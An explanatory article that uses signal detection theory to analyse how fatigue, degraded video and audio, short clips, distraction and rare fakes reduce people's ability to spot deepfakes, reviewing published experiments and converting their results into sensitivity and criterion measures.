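# How fatigue and poor viewing conditions weaken human detection of AI-generated deception

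## Sensitivity, criterion and lapses in judging what is fake

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that AI has made or altered, and a deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person or event. Software catches some deepfakes, but the last check is often a person, such as someone watching a video, an employee on the phone with a caller who sounds like the finance director, or a reviewer who approves the next action of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own). These people get tired, watch on small screens, listen over bad lines and go through hundreds of items in a sitting. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how long stretches of monitoring wear people down, nearly always with material unrelated to AI. Direct experiments on tired people and AI fakes appear to be few, so much of what can be said about the subject is inferred from other detection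 tasks.

A content moderator in the eighth hour of her shift might review a twelve-second deepfake of a mayor announcing that polling stations will close early. Something about the mouth looks slightly off to her, but the compression is bad and plenty of genuine clips look like that too, so she marks it "real" and goes on to the next one.

A reviewer who accepts a synthetic face as real after eight hours of work may have done so for at least three reasons. She may no longer be able to tell a synthetic mouth from a real one. She may have noticed the mouth as well as she would have that morning, but now want more proof before she calls anything fake. Or she may not have looked, and pressed the key her finger was resting on. A sharper picture might help in the first case but would not help in the third.

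Factories had this problem long before deepfakes. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, this is usually because they become less willing to report a fault, while their ability to tell faulty items from sound ones stays mostly intact. Remedies for one of these problems do not fix the other.

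### Two overlapping piles of evidence

Signal detection theory is a model that separates a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of item from their readiness to report one of them. Psychologists first used it to study how people detect faint tones and lights, and later applied it to X-ray reading, lie detection and jury verdicts.

The model assumes that every clip gives the viewer some amount of evidence that it is fake, represented by a single number that only she has access to. Fakes produce more evidence on average, but the amount varies because some fakes are very good, some genuine clips look odd, and attention wavers from moment to moment. Plotting how often each amount occurs gives two overlapping bell curves, one for genuine clips and one further to the right for fakes. The viewer deals with the overlap by setting a criterion, answering "fake" when the evidence is above it and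 "real" when it is below.

That gives four outcomes. A fake that she reports is a hit, and a fake that she lets through is a miss. A genuine clip that she reports is a false alarm, and a genuine clip that she passes is a correct rejection. Two proportions hold all the information: the hit rate H (the share of fakes she reports) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of genuine clips she reports). From these come the two measures:

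d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and about 16% lies to the left of one standard deviation below it, so z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets have this function, which Excel calls NORMSINV.

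The formulas can be derived by placing the centre of the genuine curve at 0, the centre of the fake curve at d′ and the cut-off at k, all measured in standard deviations. The share of genuine clips above the cut-off is F, so z(F) = −k. The share of fakes above it is H, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′, the distance between the curves. Adding the two, halving the sum and reversing its sign gives c = k − d′/2, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves. So d′ measures sensitivity, and a value of zero means the viewer cannot tell fakes from genuine clips. A positive c means that she leans towards "real", and a negative c towards "fake".

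Suppose the moderator, fresh in the morning, reports 733 of every 1,000 fakes and 281 of every 1,000 genuine clips. Then z(0.733) is 0.62 and z(0.281) is −0.58, so her d′ is about 1.20 and her c is about −0.02. She can tell fakes from genuine clips moderately well and has almost no bias toward either answer.

Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Researchers can test this with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no answers, and the assumption of equal width often looks doubtful. Values of d′ calculated from published hit and false-alarm rates, including those below, are therefore best read as approximate.

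### Three ways to miss more fakes

The table shows what else would change under each explanation if the moderator's hit rate fell from 73% to 60% by evening, with equal numbers of fake and genuine clips in the queue. The last two columns list the values calculated from the observed rates using the formulas.

| What changed since the morning | Hits | False alarms | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
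| Nothing (morning level) | 73.3% | 28.1% | 72.6% | 1.20 | −0.02 |
| Lower sensitivity | 60% | 41.6% | 59.2% | 0.46 | −0.02 |
| Higher criterion | 60% | 17.1% | 71.4% | 1.20 | 0.35 |
| Lapses on 18% of clips, all answered "real" | 60% | 23.0% | 68.5% | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Lapses on 57% of clips, answered at random | 60% | 40.6% | 59.7% | 0.49 | −0.01 |

False alarms can help show why a viewer is detecting fewer fakes. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that lower sensitivity reduces hits and increases false alarms, whereas a higher criterion reduces both. The pattern for lower sensitivity holds if the cut-off stays midway between the curves for genuine and fake items. If the fakes improve, so that their curve moves towards the genuine one, but the viewer keeps the same cut-off, the false-alarm rate stays the same and the formulas give a lower d′ and a higher c.

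A lapse is an item that the person answers without having examined it. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley list several causes: outside distractions, microsleeps, deliberate or unintended mind-wandering, and losing track of what the task was. Because the answer no longer depends on the clip, they model it as a guess. The effect of lapses depends on how the person guesses. If a moderator passes every clip she has not looked at, her hit and false-alarm rates fall in the same proportion. The formulas will then show some loss of sensitivity and some rise in criterion, although neither has changed on the clips she did look at. If she guesses at random instead, the result is almost indistinguishable from a real loss of sensitivity, as the second and last rows of figures show.

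Gyles and colleagues point out that yes-or-no data give only two numbers, H and F, while the full account has four unknowns (sensitivity, criterion, lapse rate, and how often a lapse ends in "yes"). No formula can recover all four from those two numbers alone. One way to get more information is to vary how obvious the signal is and plot the share of "yes" answers against it, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. A change of criterion moves the curve sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses and guesses keep it from reaching 100% at the top or 0% at the bottom, so someone who misses even the crudest fakes has probably stopped paying attention.

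In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) used such curves to compare the performance of 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a visual monitoring task. By the last block, participants had a higher criterion, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses. A commentary on their work, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance*, reanalysed data from 553 people on another task and, as its title suggests, identified only criterion and lapses as general mechanisms. Neither task involved AI-generated material. It is reasonable to infer that all three failures also occur in people who check for deepfakes, but these studies did not test this.

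Percent correct, the figure that most deepfake studies lead with, hides nearly all of this. Between the morning row and the row for a higher criterion, overall accuracy falls only from 72.6% to 71.4%, while missed fakes rise from 267 to 400 per thousand fakes. The extra misses barely lower accuracy because the moderator also wrongly reports fewer genuine clips. If only one clip in a hundred were fake, her accuracy would rise from about 72% to 83%, even though she caught fewer fakes.

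Hit rates alone are no better, and even hit and false-alarm rates together can fail when they are very high or very low. If a reviewer almost never reports anything, their false-alarm rate starts near zero and can hardly fall further. Skinner and Giesbrecht note that a higher criterion and lower sensitivity then look the same.

### Which answer counts as positive

Some papers on deepfakes treat "fake" as the positive class, while others treat "authentic" as positive, so that a "false positive" is a fake that someone believed. Applying the formulas without checking which convention a paper uses gives misleading results.

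In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 24 viewers as they watched 104 silent clips of about 13 seconds each. The paper treats "genuine" as the positive response, so its recall of 0.88 is the share of genuine clips that viewers accepted, and its false-positive rate of 26.68% is the share of fakes they accepted. A reader who took recall to mean the share of fakes caught would credit the viewers with 88%, when they caught 73%. For detecting fakes, the hit rate is 1 minus the published false-positive rate, or 0.733, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the recall, or 0.118. These rates give a d′ of about 1.81 and a c of about +0.28. Without the conversion, d′ would be the same but c would be −0.28, wrongly suggesting that the viewers tended to judge clips fake when they tended to judge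 them genuine.

(This study needs a second caution. The researchers never asked whether a clip was real or fake. They asked whether the speaker was, say, Barack Obama, and counted "yes" as accepting the clip as authentic. A viewer who noticed a face swap might still have answered "yes". The manipulated half of the set also included genuine footage of look-alikes, whom the viewers turned down 92% of the time. Without the look-alikes the hit rate is 70%, the false-alarm rate 13% and d′ about 1.65.)

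Even a single paper can use the labels inconsistently. The systematic review *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) defines a false positive in a table as a genuine item that someone called fake, but its text uses the term for a fake that someone called real. Readers can avoid this confusion by ignoring the labels and checking how many of the fakes and how many of the genuine items people called fake.

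### How well people do to begin with

Estimating how much fatigue reduces detection requires a baseline, and many studies of AI-generated material provide one. The broadest, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.54%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.87% to 62.10%, so the pooled result is consistent with guessing. The table below gives the review's results by medium, with intervals in brackets, alongside those of two large single studies. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, 1,276 people classified items in surveys built to resemble an online news feed. *Is this real?*, a University of Florida study by Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), used faces and talking heads.

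| Medium | Diel and colleagues | *As Good as a Coin Toss* | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | 53.2% (42.1–64.6) | 49.4% | 49% |
| Video | 57.3% (47.8–66.6) | 50.7% silent, 54.5% with sound | 63% |
| Audio | 62.1% (38.2–83.2) | 53.7% | not tested |
| Text | 52.0% (37.4–65.9) | not tested | not tested |

The intervals in the first column are so wide that its ranking of the media means little. Audio ranks first there, based on eight results. Still images are near the bottom in all three columns, though "at chance" may slightly understate how well people judge faces. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants and found that 56.1% of judgments were correct, which is reliably above chance, though results differed widely between studies.

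Somoray and colleagues, who reviewed 40 studies up to December 2023, found higher average accuracy, from 57.6% to 75.43%, where researchers asked directly whether an item was fake. The range is higher partly because they excluded wholly invented faces and kept only fakes that imitate an existing person, and partly because of the task. The 75.43% comes from a forced-choice experiment, which in that kind of study means showing a real and a fake item side by side, a comparison that a moderator or an employee on a call hardly ever gets to make. When items appeared one after another, the figure was 69.92%. Signal detection theory predicts higher scores on pairs, because a person choosing between two items needs no criterion and has two pieces of evidence to compare. Someone with a d′ of 1.20 should score at most 73% on single clips and 80% on pairs.

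The Florida study allows comparisons between people and software and between still and moving faces. In the first part, 2,203 students rated 200 faces on a scale from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). Half were photographs and half came from StyleGAN2, an image generator. In the second part, 1,901 students rated 70 ten-second clips of people talking, half of them deepfakes. The ratings did not fit the assumptions behind d′, so the researchers used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person could tell which is real in a pair of one real and one fake item. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The students averaged 0.53 on still faces and 0.67 on video.

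Software showed the opposite pattern. A neural network sorted the still faces with 97% accuracy, while the better of two video detectors managed 49%. That detector flagged 83% of the deepfakes but also 86% of the genuine clips, so in the terms used above it had no sensitivity and a very low criterion. In the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*, Brian Cahill, one of the researchers, attributes the human advantage on video to its richer cues. He may well be right, but the comparison was narrow. The researchers tested only two video detectors, deliberately choosing ones that had not trained on the collection the clips came from, so the result may not hold for detectors in general. The fakes came from generators several years old, and there is little reason to expect people to do better against those of 2026.

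Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also count "real" as the positive answer, so their results are converted here to make "fake" the positive answer. Their students called 31% of the fake faces and 33% of the real ones fake, which gives a d′ of about −0.06, effectively zero, and a c of about +0.47. On video they called 50% of the fakes and 25% of the genuine clips fake, for a d′ of about 0.67 and a c of about +0.34. The news-feed survey gave results similar to those for still faces. People judged 64.6% of authentic items correctly but only 38.8% of synthetic ones, so d′ was about 0.09 and c about +0.33. All of these groups leaned towards "real" even without working a shift first.

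Some fakes are far easier to detect. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, participants who watched presidential speeches with sound correctly identified 85% of the real videos and 87% of the deepfakes, a d′ of about 2.2. When the researchers used improved deepfakes with computer-generated speech, participants caught 72% of them, and d′ was about 1.7. In *Warning*, an earlier experiment on voice clips, listeners misjudged about a quarter of the clips. People's baseline ability to detect fakes therefore depends on the kind of fake, and ranges from none to quite good.

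### What is left for fatigue to take

The more sensitivity viewers start with, the more harm its loss can do. If exhaustion wiped out viewers' ability to judge the political speeches but left their criterion in the middle, their hit rate would fall from 87% to about 52%. For the Florida videos, the same total loss would lower hits from 50% to about 37% and raise false alarms from 25% to about 37%. It would change nothing for the still faces, because people already could not tell the real ones from the fakes.

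Even when a viewer's sensitivity (d′) is already zero, a change in criterion or an increase in lapses can still lower the hit rate, even to zero. The viewer may become more reluctant to answer "fake", or may stop looking and pass everything. Suppose that a tired viewer of still faces calls 15% of the fakes fake instead of 31%. With no sensitivity, she will also call about 15% of the real faces fake. Her accuracy stays at about 50%, so a manager who tracks accuracy will conclude that long hours do no damage.

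In one sense the manager would be right, since her reports were no better than a random draw. But their value also depends on what happens to the reported clips. If each one gets a better check, such as a call to the supposed speaker on a number the organisation already has, then even random reports send 31% of the fakes to someone who can catch them. Halving the reports would halve the number of genuine faces checked needlessly, but half of those fakes would also miss the better check.

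These are group averages. Individual students' AUC scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.92 on still faces and from 0.35 to 0.98 on video. Some of that spread is due to chance, especially with only 70 clips each. Still, a team that performs at chance on average may include a few people who can tell real from fake when rested, and fatigue could reduce their sensitivity.

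## Poor pictures, poor sound, short clips and distraction

Even a rested and willing viewer can judge only the evidence that reaches her. A clip that has been sent through two messaging apps to a phone contains less of that evidence than the original file, and a viewer who is also answering an email will miss some of what remains.

### How a bad channel moves the two curves

An encoder is a program that shrinks a video for storage or sending. It cuts each frame into small blocks and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, most roughly for the fine ones, many of which drop to zero. From one frame to the next, it stores mainly what has changed, and it often drops small changes too. The flaws in a decent face swap tend to be fine patterns and small changes, such as a faint seam along the jaw or skin that shimmers while the head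 is still, so the encoder discards them along with the film grain.

In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) put 10,000 real and AI-made videos through simulated uploads to six platforms, including WhatsApp, TikTok and X, in chains of up to 20 uploads. In one example, they compared maps of the fine noise in a real frame and an AI-generated version of it. At first the generated frame had stray edges scattered over smooth areas such as sky and smoke, but after 20 uploads these were gone. Both maps then showed only the main object's outline and the encoder's block pattern, and the fine noise in the two frames was almost indistinguishable. *DiffFake* (2025), a paper on detection software, also attributes software's worse performance on heavily compressed images to the loss of such traces.

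Noise maps show the traces that software uses, though, and people probably never saw most of them. Human viewers rely on coarser flaws, which should survive heavier compression.

Compression also adds blocky patches and smears around a moving mouth to genuine footage, and someone looking for signs of fakery may well mistake these flaws for them. Cameras add flaws too. Liu and colleagues included real clips with coloured fringes, low-light grain, autofocus that drifts in and out, and the slant that phone cameras give to fast-moving objects, because all of these can resemble a video generator's mistakes.

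Software shrinks a picture by averaging its pixels. When a frame is reduced to a quarter of its width and height, each new pixel is the average of 16 old ones. A one-pixel speck that was 16 grey levels brighter than its surroundings ends up one level brighter, too small a difference to notice.

A small screen has a similar effect even when the file is perfect. People with normal sight can separate details about one-sixtieth of a degree apart. A face 12 centimetres tall on a laptop 60 centimetres away covers about 11 degrees, or about 680 distinguishable rows. A face 2 centimetres tall in the corner of a phone 35 centimetres away covers about 3 degrees, or about 200 rows.

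Telephones remove detail from voices, much as video encoders remove it from faces. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, while a young adult can hear up to nearly 20,000. Much of the sound of breathing and of the letter "s" lies above that range, as would any high-pitched artefact of a voice clone. Mobile and internet calls often carry a wider range, but they add dropouts and warbling when the connection is weak.

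Poor quality erases cues in fakes, which moves their evidence curve towards the genuine one, and adds flaws to genuine items, which moves the genuine curve towards the fakes. The curves probably also widen when quality varies from clip to clip, because viewers then see good and bad versions of both kinds. Each of these changes makes d′ smaller.

### Five viewing conditions compared

The most useful experiment on human judges is by Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*. It used AI-made fakes, so its results need no translation from another task. (The morning hit and false-alarm rates of the moderator in the previous section are its baseline figures.)

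The researchers took 300 real clips of single faces and one deepfake made from each. They removed the sound, cut the clips to 12 seconds and cropped them to 360 by 360 pixels. Each participant judged up to 100 clips, one at a time, as real or fake, and learned after every answer whether it was right. No participant saw both a real clip and the fake made from it. In the baseline condition half the clips were fake and there was no time limit. The other conditions each changed one thing:

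- Degraded video: the researchers compressed the clips at a "constant rate factor" of 40, on a scale where 18 looks lossless and 23 to 28 is acceptable. The result was blurred and jagged.
- Short clips: the video disappeared after two seconds.
- Digit counting: nine digits appeared on the video, one every 0.45 seconds, and participants counted the odd ones while judging the face. They judged 50 clips instead of 100.
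- Rare fakes: only 20% of the clips were fake.

The paper reports 900 participants, 180 per condition. About half of them seem to have watched fakes with artificially amplified flaws, a software aid covered in a later section, so the results for ordinary deepfakes probably rest on about 90 people per condition. This estimate is based on the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests and the plan to have 15 people judge each video.

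| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Significant change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.3% | 28.1% | 1.29 | −0.01 | |
| Degraded video | 65.5% | 40% | about 0.65 | −0.08 | Lower sensitivity |
| Two-second clips | 65.3% | 28% | 1.04 | 0.11 | Lower sensitivity, higher criterion |
| Digit counting | 67.4% | 31% | 1.03 | 0.03 | Lower sensitivity |
| 20% fakes | 54.8% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 | Higher criterion |

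The published d′ and c are averages of individual scores, so the baseline is 1.29 here but 1.20 when calculated from the group's rates. The published table gives a d′ of 4.57 for degraded video, which must be a misprint because it would mean near-perfect performance. The table above instead uses the value that the hit and false-alarm rates imply. The 2023 preprint, *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence*, assigns the criterion statistics for short clips and for rare fakes to the wrong conditions. In the published version, the large criterion effect belongs to rare fakes, and the values of c confirm this.

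Degraded video harmed detection more than two-second clips did, but hit rates alone would not show this because they were practically the same in both conditions. Compression raised false alarms from 28% to 40%, while short clips did not change them. Sensitivity fell by 1.39 standard deviations (of the differences between people) for degraded video, compared with 0.48 for short clips and 0.46 for digit counting.

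The rates for degraded video fit the two-curve account rather well. If the genuine curve is centred at 0 under baseline conditions, the fake curve is centred at 1.20 and the cut-off is at 0.58. If viewers of the degraded clips kept that cut-off, their 40% false-alarm rate places the centre of the genuine curve at 0.33, and their 65.5% hit rate places the centre of the fake curve at 0.98. Fakes therefore looked somewhat more genuine, and genuine clips looked more fake by a slightly larger amount. This assumes that the cut-off and the widths of the curves stayed the same. Viewers who received feedback on every clip may have moved their cut-off, and the two rates are not enough to tell whether they did.

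The higher criterion for short clips may arise because two seconds contain fewer of a fake's flaws. By the same arithmetic, this raises the calculated criterion just as better fakes would, even if viewers keep the same cut-off relative to the genuine clips, which is consistent with the false-alarm rate of 28%. On the figures in the table, this explanation gives a c of about 0.10, very close to the published 0.11. It seems at least as likely as the interpretation by Josephs and colleagues, that people become biased towards "real" when rushed.

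A simple model shows how quickly flaws run out. If a visible flaw occurs at random about once every four seconds, a 12-second fake has a 95% chance of containing at least one, and a two-second fake has a 39% chance. In practice the baseline viewers did not wait for the whole clip. Their median response time was 2.8 seconds, by which point the chance would be about 50%. That may be why cutting the clips to a sixth of their length cost only eight percentage points of hits. (A limit on how long the clip is visible also differs from a deadline for the answer, which comes up later with time pressure.)

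Digit counting is harder to interpret because the digits appeared on the video itself. Besides taking up attention, they drew the eyes away from the mouth and jaw and may have covered part of the face. The task is therefore closer to half-watching a clip while reading a message beside it than to watching it while worrying about a meeting. Josephs and colleagues dropped participants who counted badly, so those who remained were at least doing both tasks.

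Rare fakes did the most damage to hits, and did it through the criterion, for reasons that the next section takes up.

The baseline session took about 15 minutes, so participants were not worn out, and none faced two of the conditions at once. Josephs and colleagues think the effects may be cumulative. If the losses of sensitivity added up, a distracted person watching two seconds of degraded video would have a d′ of about 0.1 or 0.2, close to guessing. The real figure could be higher, because once compression has erased a flaw, distraction cannot make it any harder to spot. Nobody appears to have tested the conditions together.

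### Do the results hold for newer fakes?

The fakes in that experiment came from the 2019 preview set of the Deepfake Detection Challenge. The researchers removed every deepfake that they could not tell from the original face, along with the most obviously broken ones, so all the remaining fakes had some flaw. They add in their preprint that close-up faces from a single source, with feedback after each answer, probably made detection easier than it would be elsewhere. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the hit rates, and even those differences may not carry over to better fakes.

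No one seems to have repeated the full design with current material. The closest study is a test of resolution in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which showed 271 people 20 silent five-second clips each. Every clip in the pool had a low-resolution and a high-resolution version, and the deepfakes came from ten generators published between 2021 and 2024. Human AUC was more than 8 points (out of 100) higher at high resolution, while the average across all detectors, including people, rose by only 1.9 points.

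The direction of the effect agrees with Josephs and colleagues, but its size needs careful interpretation. Hasan and colleagues averaged each video's ratings across viewers before calculating performance, which cancels out much of individual viewers' error. Their human AUC of 93 and d′ of 7.01 are therefore scores for a crowd, and no individual could plausibly reach that d′. The 8-point gain shows that resolution matters to the pooled judgement, but not how much it matters to one person judging one clip. Even with pooled ratings, viewers caught only 47.5% of the fakes from four generators that the researchers class as state of the art.

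Liu and colleagues tested clips closer to what people see online. They asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists to judge 22 of their re-encoded clips, 12 of them fake. Viewers caught 44.5% of the fakes and mistook 33% of the genuine clips for fakes, for a d′ of about 0.30 and a c of about +0.29. Their accuracy was 54.7%, about what they would have scored by calling every clip fake. The specialists caught even fewer fakes (33%), but 13 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

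The viewers never saw clean versions of the clips, so their poor scores may reflect good fakes rather than compression. The scores by type of clip don't suggest that compression made detection harder either. The undergraduates did best, at 65%, on the clips chosen to represent compression, though there were only four of these and every clip in the set had been re-encoded.

Poor picture or sound quality, like fatigue, can do little to reduce sensitivity in people who can already barely tell fakes from genuine material. People often have this difficulty with good fakes of still faces, as *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) also concludes from earlier experiments. The flaws that a poor copy adds to genuine pictures could still make these viewers answer "fake" more often. Researchers have started to treat the viewing device as a separate factor, as in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated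 Portraits* (2026), but phones should impair detection most in video with flaws that would be visible on a larger screen. This last point is an inference from the resolution results and the limits of eyesight.

Poor conditions can also remove a whole source of evidence, as when someone watches with the sound off. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, asked 195 people which cues they had used to judge deepfake videos. When people identified videos correctly, they often mentioned visual appearance, the voice and intuition together. This is a correlation in self-reports, but it fits the common-sense expectation that a muted clip or a switched-off camera weakens detection by more than the loss of those cues alone, because people also can't compare the voice with the face.

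### Voices on a bad line

Cloned voices are a standard tool of phone fraud, yet most listening tests sound nothing like a phone call. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of synthetic voices in phone scams, points out that researchers mostly play short clips of neutral or scripted sentences without context. Prasad and colleagues (2022) compared people and software on deepfake videos sent over noisy channels, and Josephs and colleagues cite that study as evidence that poor transmission can hide even obvious signs of a fake. A similar study of cloned voices on real phone lines is hard to find.

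*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which the quality of the synthetic audio affected whether people recognised a synthetic voice, as did knowing in advance that they might hear one. The quality of the line has a different effect from the quality of the clone. A poor clone is easier to catch because it has more flaws, but a poor line hides the flaws of any clone.

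The cues that listeners say they use suggest how a poor connection might affect their judgements. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of four newsreaders and asked 30 people to explain each of their judgements. Listeners took glitches, static, sudden drops in volume, a muffled or flat sound, mumbling and badly articulated word endings as signs of a fake. They took breathing, lip smacks, microphone pops and a clear or scratchy voice as signs of a real person, and treated pauses as a sign of a real voice more often than of a fake.

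A weak phone connection gives a genuine caller's voice nearly everything on the first list, and a narrow frequency band removes much of the second. Listeners who kept to these rules on the phone would report more genuine callers, as the viewers of degraded video reported more genuine clips. The rules would also help them less with fakes, because the line would add flaws similar to those of a clone. Rhythm, word choice and pauses should survive best. All this is inference, because Gohsen and colleagues played lossless recordings through laptop speakers in a quiet room.

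Eight of the 12 earlier experiments on voice clones that Gohsen and colleagues reviewed were online surveys, in which researchers could not control whether people used headphones or sat in a noisy room. Differences in listening conditions may therefore explain some of the variation in published accuracy, which mostly falls between 60% and 80% but goes as low as 16% for clips that mix real and fake speech.

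### What distraction does

Gohsen and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to study distraction, and they believe it was the first to do so with cloned voices. Each participant judged 24 clips of 11 to 15 seconds while doing nothing else, and 24 while watching digits change on a screen every 0.8 seconds. They had to press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Half the participants started with each condition.

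Accuracy was 68% without the digits and 66% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.6). This does little to contradict Josephs and colleagues, whose viewers did lose sensitivity when counting digits. The loss they measured was about 4 points of accuracy. A rough 95% interval for this experiment, calculated from the published averages, spreads and correlation, runs from about 4 points better with the digits to about 8 points worse, so a loss of that size is well within it. With 30 participants, the experiment could only have detected a larger effect.

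The two distractions also differed in difficulty and in whether they used the same sense as the detection task. In the voice experiment, people watched for a 3 after a 1, which is easy. Only 11 of the 30 found judging voices easier without this task, and six found it harder without it. In the video experiment, people counted odd digits, which means keeping a running total. The voice experiment's digits were visual while the evidence was in the sound, so the tasks did not compete for the same sense. In the video experiment, the digits and the evidence were in the same few square centimetres of screen. Distraction plausibly harms detection most when it uses the same sense as the detection task, but no experiment has compared the combinations directly.

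Under load, accuracy on fake voices varied more between people, with the standard deviation rising from 17 percentage points to 24, while on genuine voices it fell from 19 to 14. Perhaps some people coped and others stopped listening properly. But each person heard only about 12 fake clips in each condition, so much of the variation on fake voices is noise. If lapses in listening do explain the wider spread, a team's average accuracy could stay the same under distraction while a few members missed nearly every fake.

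The experiment found no evidence that distracted people switch to cruder cues, such as a robotic tone or an implausible story, and give up on details like word endings. In a further test, participants judged eight news clips that paired the voice with related footage but did not show the speaker. They gave much the same reasons as before. One participant, however, said the footage made a clip more believable and answered "real" because of it. People's own accounts of their cues are weak evidence and may miss changes they are unaware of.

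More surprisingly, accuracy rose to 75% with the footage. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that a second stimulus may help people to concentrate. Practice may also explain the rise, since these eight clips always came last. Accuracy had already risen from 65% in the first block to 68% in the second, though that increase was not significant. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a much larger experiment with 1,768 people, detection of fake voices improved over successive rounds, which gives the practice explanation some support. It would be unwise to conclude that a busy screen helps until an experiment puts the footage first.

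Response times are not conclusive either. In *Human Cognitive Processing Strategies in the Detection of AI-Generated Synthetic Media*, Yue Liu (2026) found that 57 students spent about 32 seconds on a news item and 12 on a video, and she attributes the difference to mental load. But the news items had to be read, which may explain the extra time, and she did not vary or measure load.

### When bad quality makes genuine material look fake

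The false alarms under degraded video suggest that poor quality makes people doubt genuine clips. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that examine this more directly, using data from 2023. Each participant watched one version of a talk about viruses by a presenter they did not know, rated how credible it was from 1 to 7, and said whether they thought the video had been "digitally altered".

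In the first experiment, some participants saw the original recording and others saw it with a ghosting effect, a semi-transparent copy of the picture that drifted ahead of the original and then fell behind. Of the 171 people who saw ghosting, 126 (74%) said the video had been altered, compared with 22 of the 162 (14%) who saw the original. Average credibility was 5.8 with ghosting and 6.2 without it.

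The second experiment used a milder ghosting effect and added two sound faults. The third replaced the presenter's face, voice or both with synthetic versions.

| Version of the talk | Called it altered |
|---|---|
| *Second experiment (355 people)* | |
| Original | 10% |
| Mild echo | 23% |
| Sound one second late | 41% |
| Ghosting | 63% |
| *Third experiment (365 people)* | |
| Original | 14% |
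| Synthetic voice | 32% |
| Synthetic face | 42% |
| Synthetic face and voice | 54% |

Ghosting on a real recording therefore drew more reports of alteration than a deepfake with a synthetic face and voice did. One weakness of this comparison is that it draws on two experiments with different participants. A bigger one is that the researchers had digitally altered the ghosted video, so "yes" was a correct answer and didn't necessarily mean the viewer suspected AI. The delayed sound is perhaps more informative, because 41% called that video altered even though anyone who makes video calls has seen a bad connection cause the same delay.

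Most people in the ghosting group of the first experiment thought the video had been altered, yet the group's average credibility rating for the talk was still near 6 out of 7. In the second experiment, neither the ghosting nor the sound faults lowered credibility significantly below that of the original. Across all three experiments, however, people who thought the video had been altered tended to find it less credible, with correlations between −0.25 and −0.40. The subject may matter, because few viewers have reason to doubt a neutral talk about measles, and they could judge a blurred clip of a politician taking a bribe quite differently.

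Listeners seem to trust genuine voices less than they used to, even without distortion. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, they caught 71.2% of fakes, close to the 72.9% in a comparable 2021 experiment, although the fakes were newer. But they correctly accepted only 64.1% of genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. These rates convert to a fall in d′ from about 1.21 to 0.92, mostly because of extra false alarms. Genuine callers on bad lines therefore face listeners who are already more suspicious.

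Live video calls combine most of these problems. The face is small, the video is heavily compressed, the sound lags, and the conversation competes with the inspection for attention. Direct tests of how well people detect deepfakes on live calls appear to be scarce, but a hypothetical example shows how a poor connection can weaken a clue. Suppose that on a good connection the picture sticks around the mouth in 40% of fake calls and 5% of genuine ones, making the glitch 8 times as likely in a fake call. On a poor connection the figures might be 60% and 40%, making it only 1.5 times as likely. An employee would then be right to give the glitch less weight. A fraudster can deliberately make the clue this weak, because the caller chooses the camera and lighting and can degrade the connection.

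In their preprint, Josephs and colleagues suggest warning people that blurry videos hide flaws well and that unusual claims in such videos deserve particular suspicion. The advice is reasonable, but suspicion alone only lowers the criterion for calling a clip fake, which produces many false alarms when sensitivity is low. To catch 73% of fakes in the degraded clips, as the baseline viewers did in the clear ones, people would also have had to report about 49% of the genuine clips as fake.

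## Rare fakes and the habit of answering "real"

In most deepfake experiments, half the items are fake, but few people encounter that proportion at work. A finance clerk may take thousands of genuine calls for every cloned voice. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that Drolsbach and Pröllochs found AI-generated content in only 5% of about 90,000 misleading posts on X. The share has probably grown since their May 2025 preprint, but deceptive AI fakes must still be much rarer among all posts than among misleading ones.

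Prevalence, the share of items that are fake, changes how much evidence a viewer should want before she answers "fake". It doesn't change the clips themselves, so a fake has the same seam along the jaw whether fakes make up one in a thousand clips or half of them.

### How much evidence a rare fake needs

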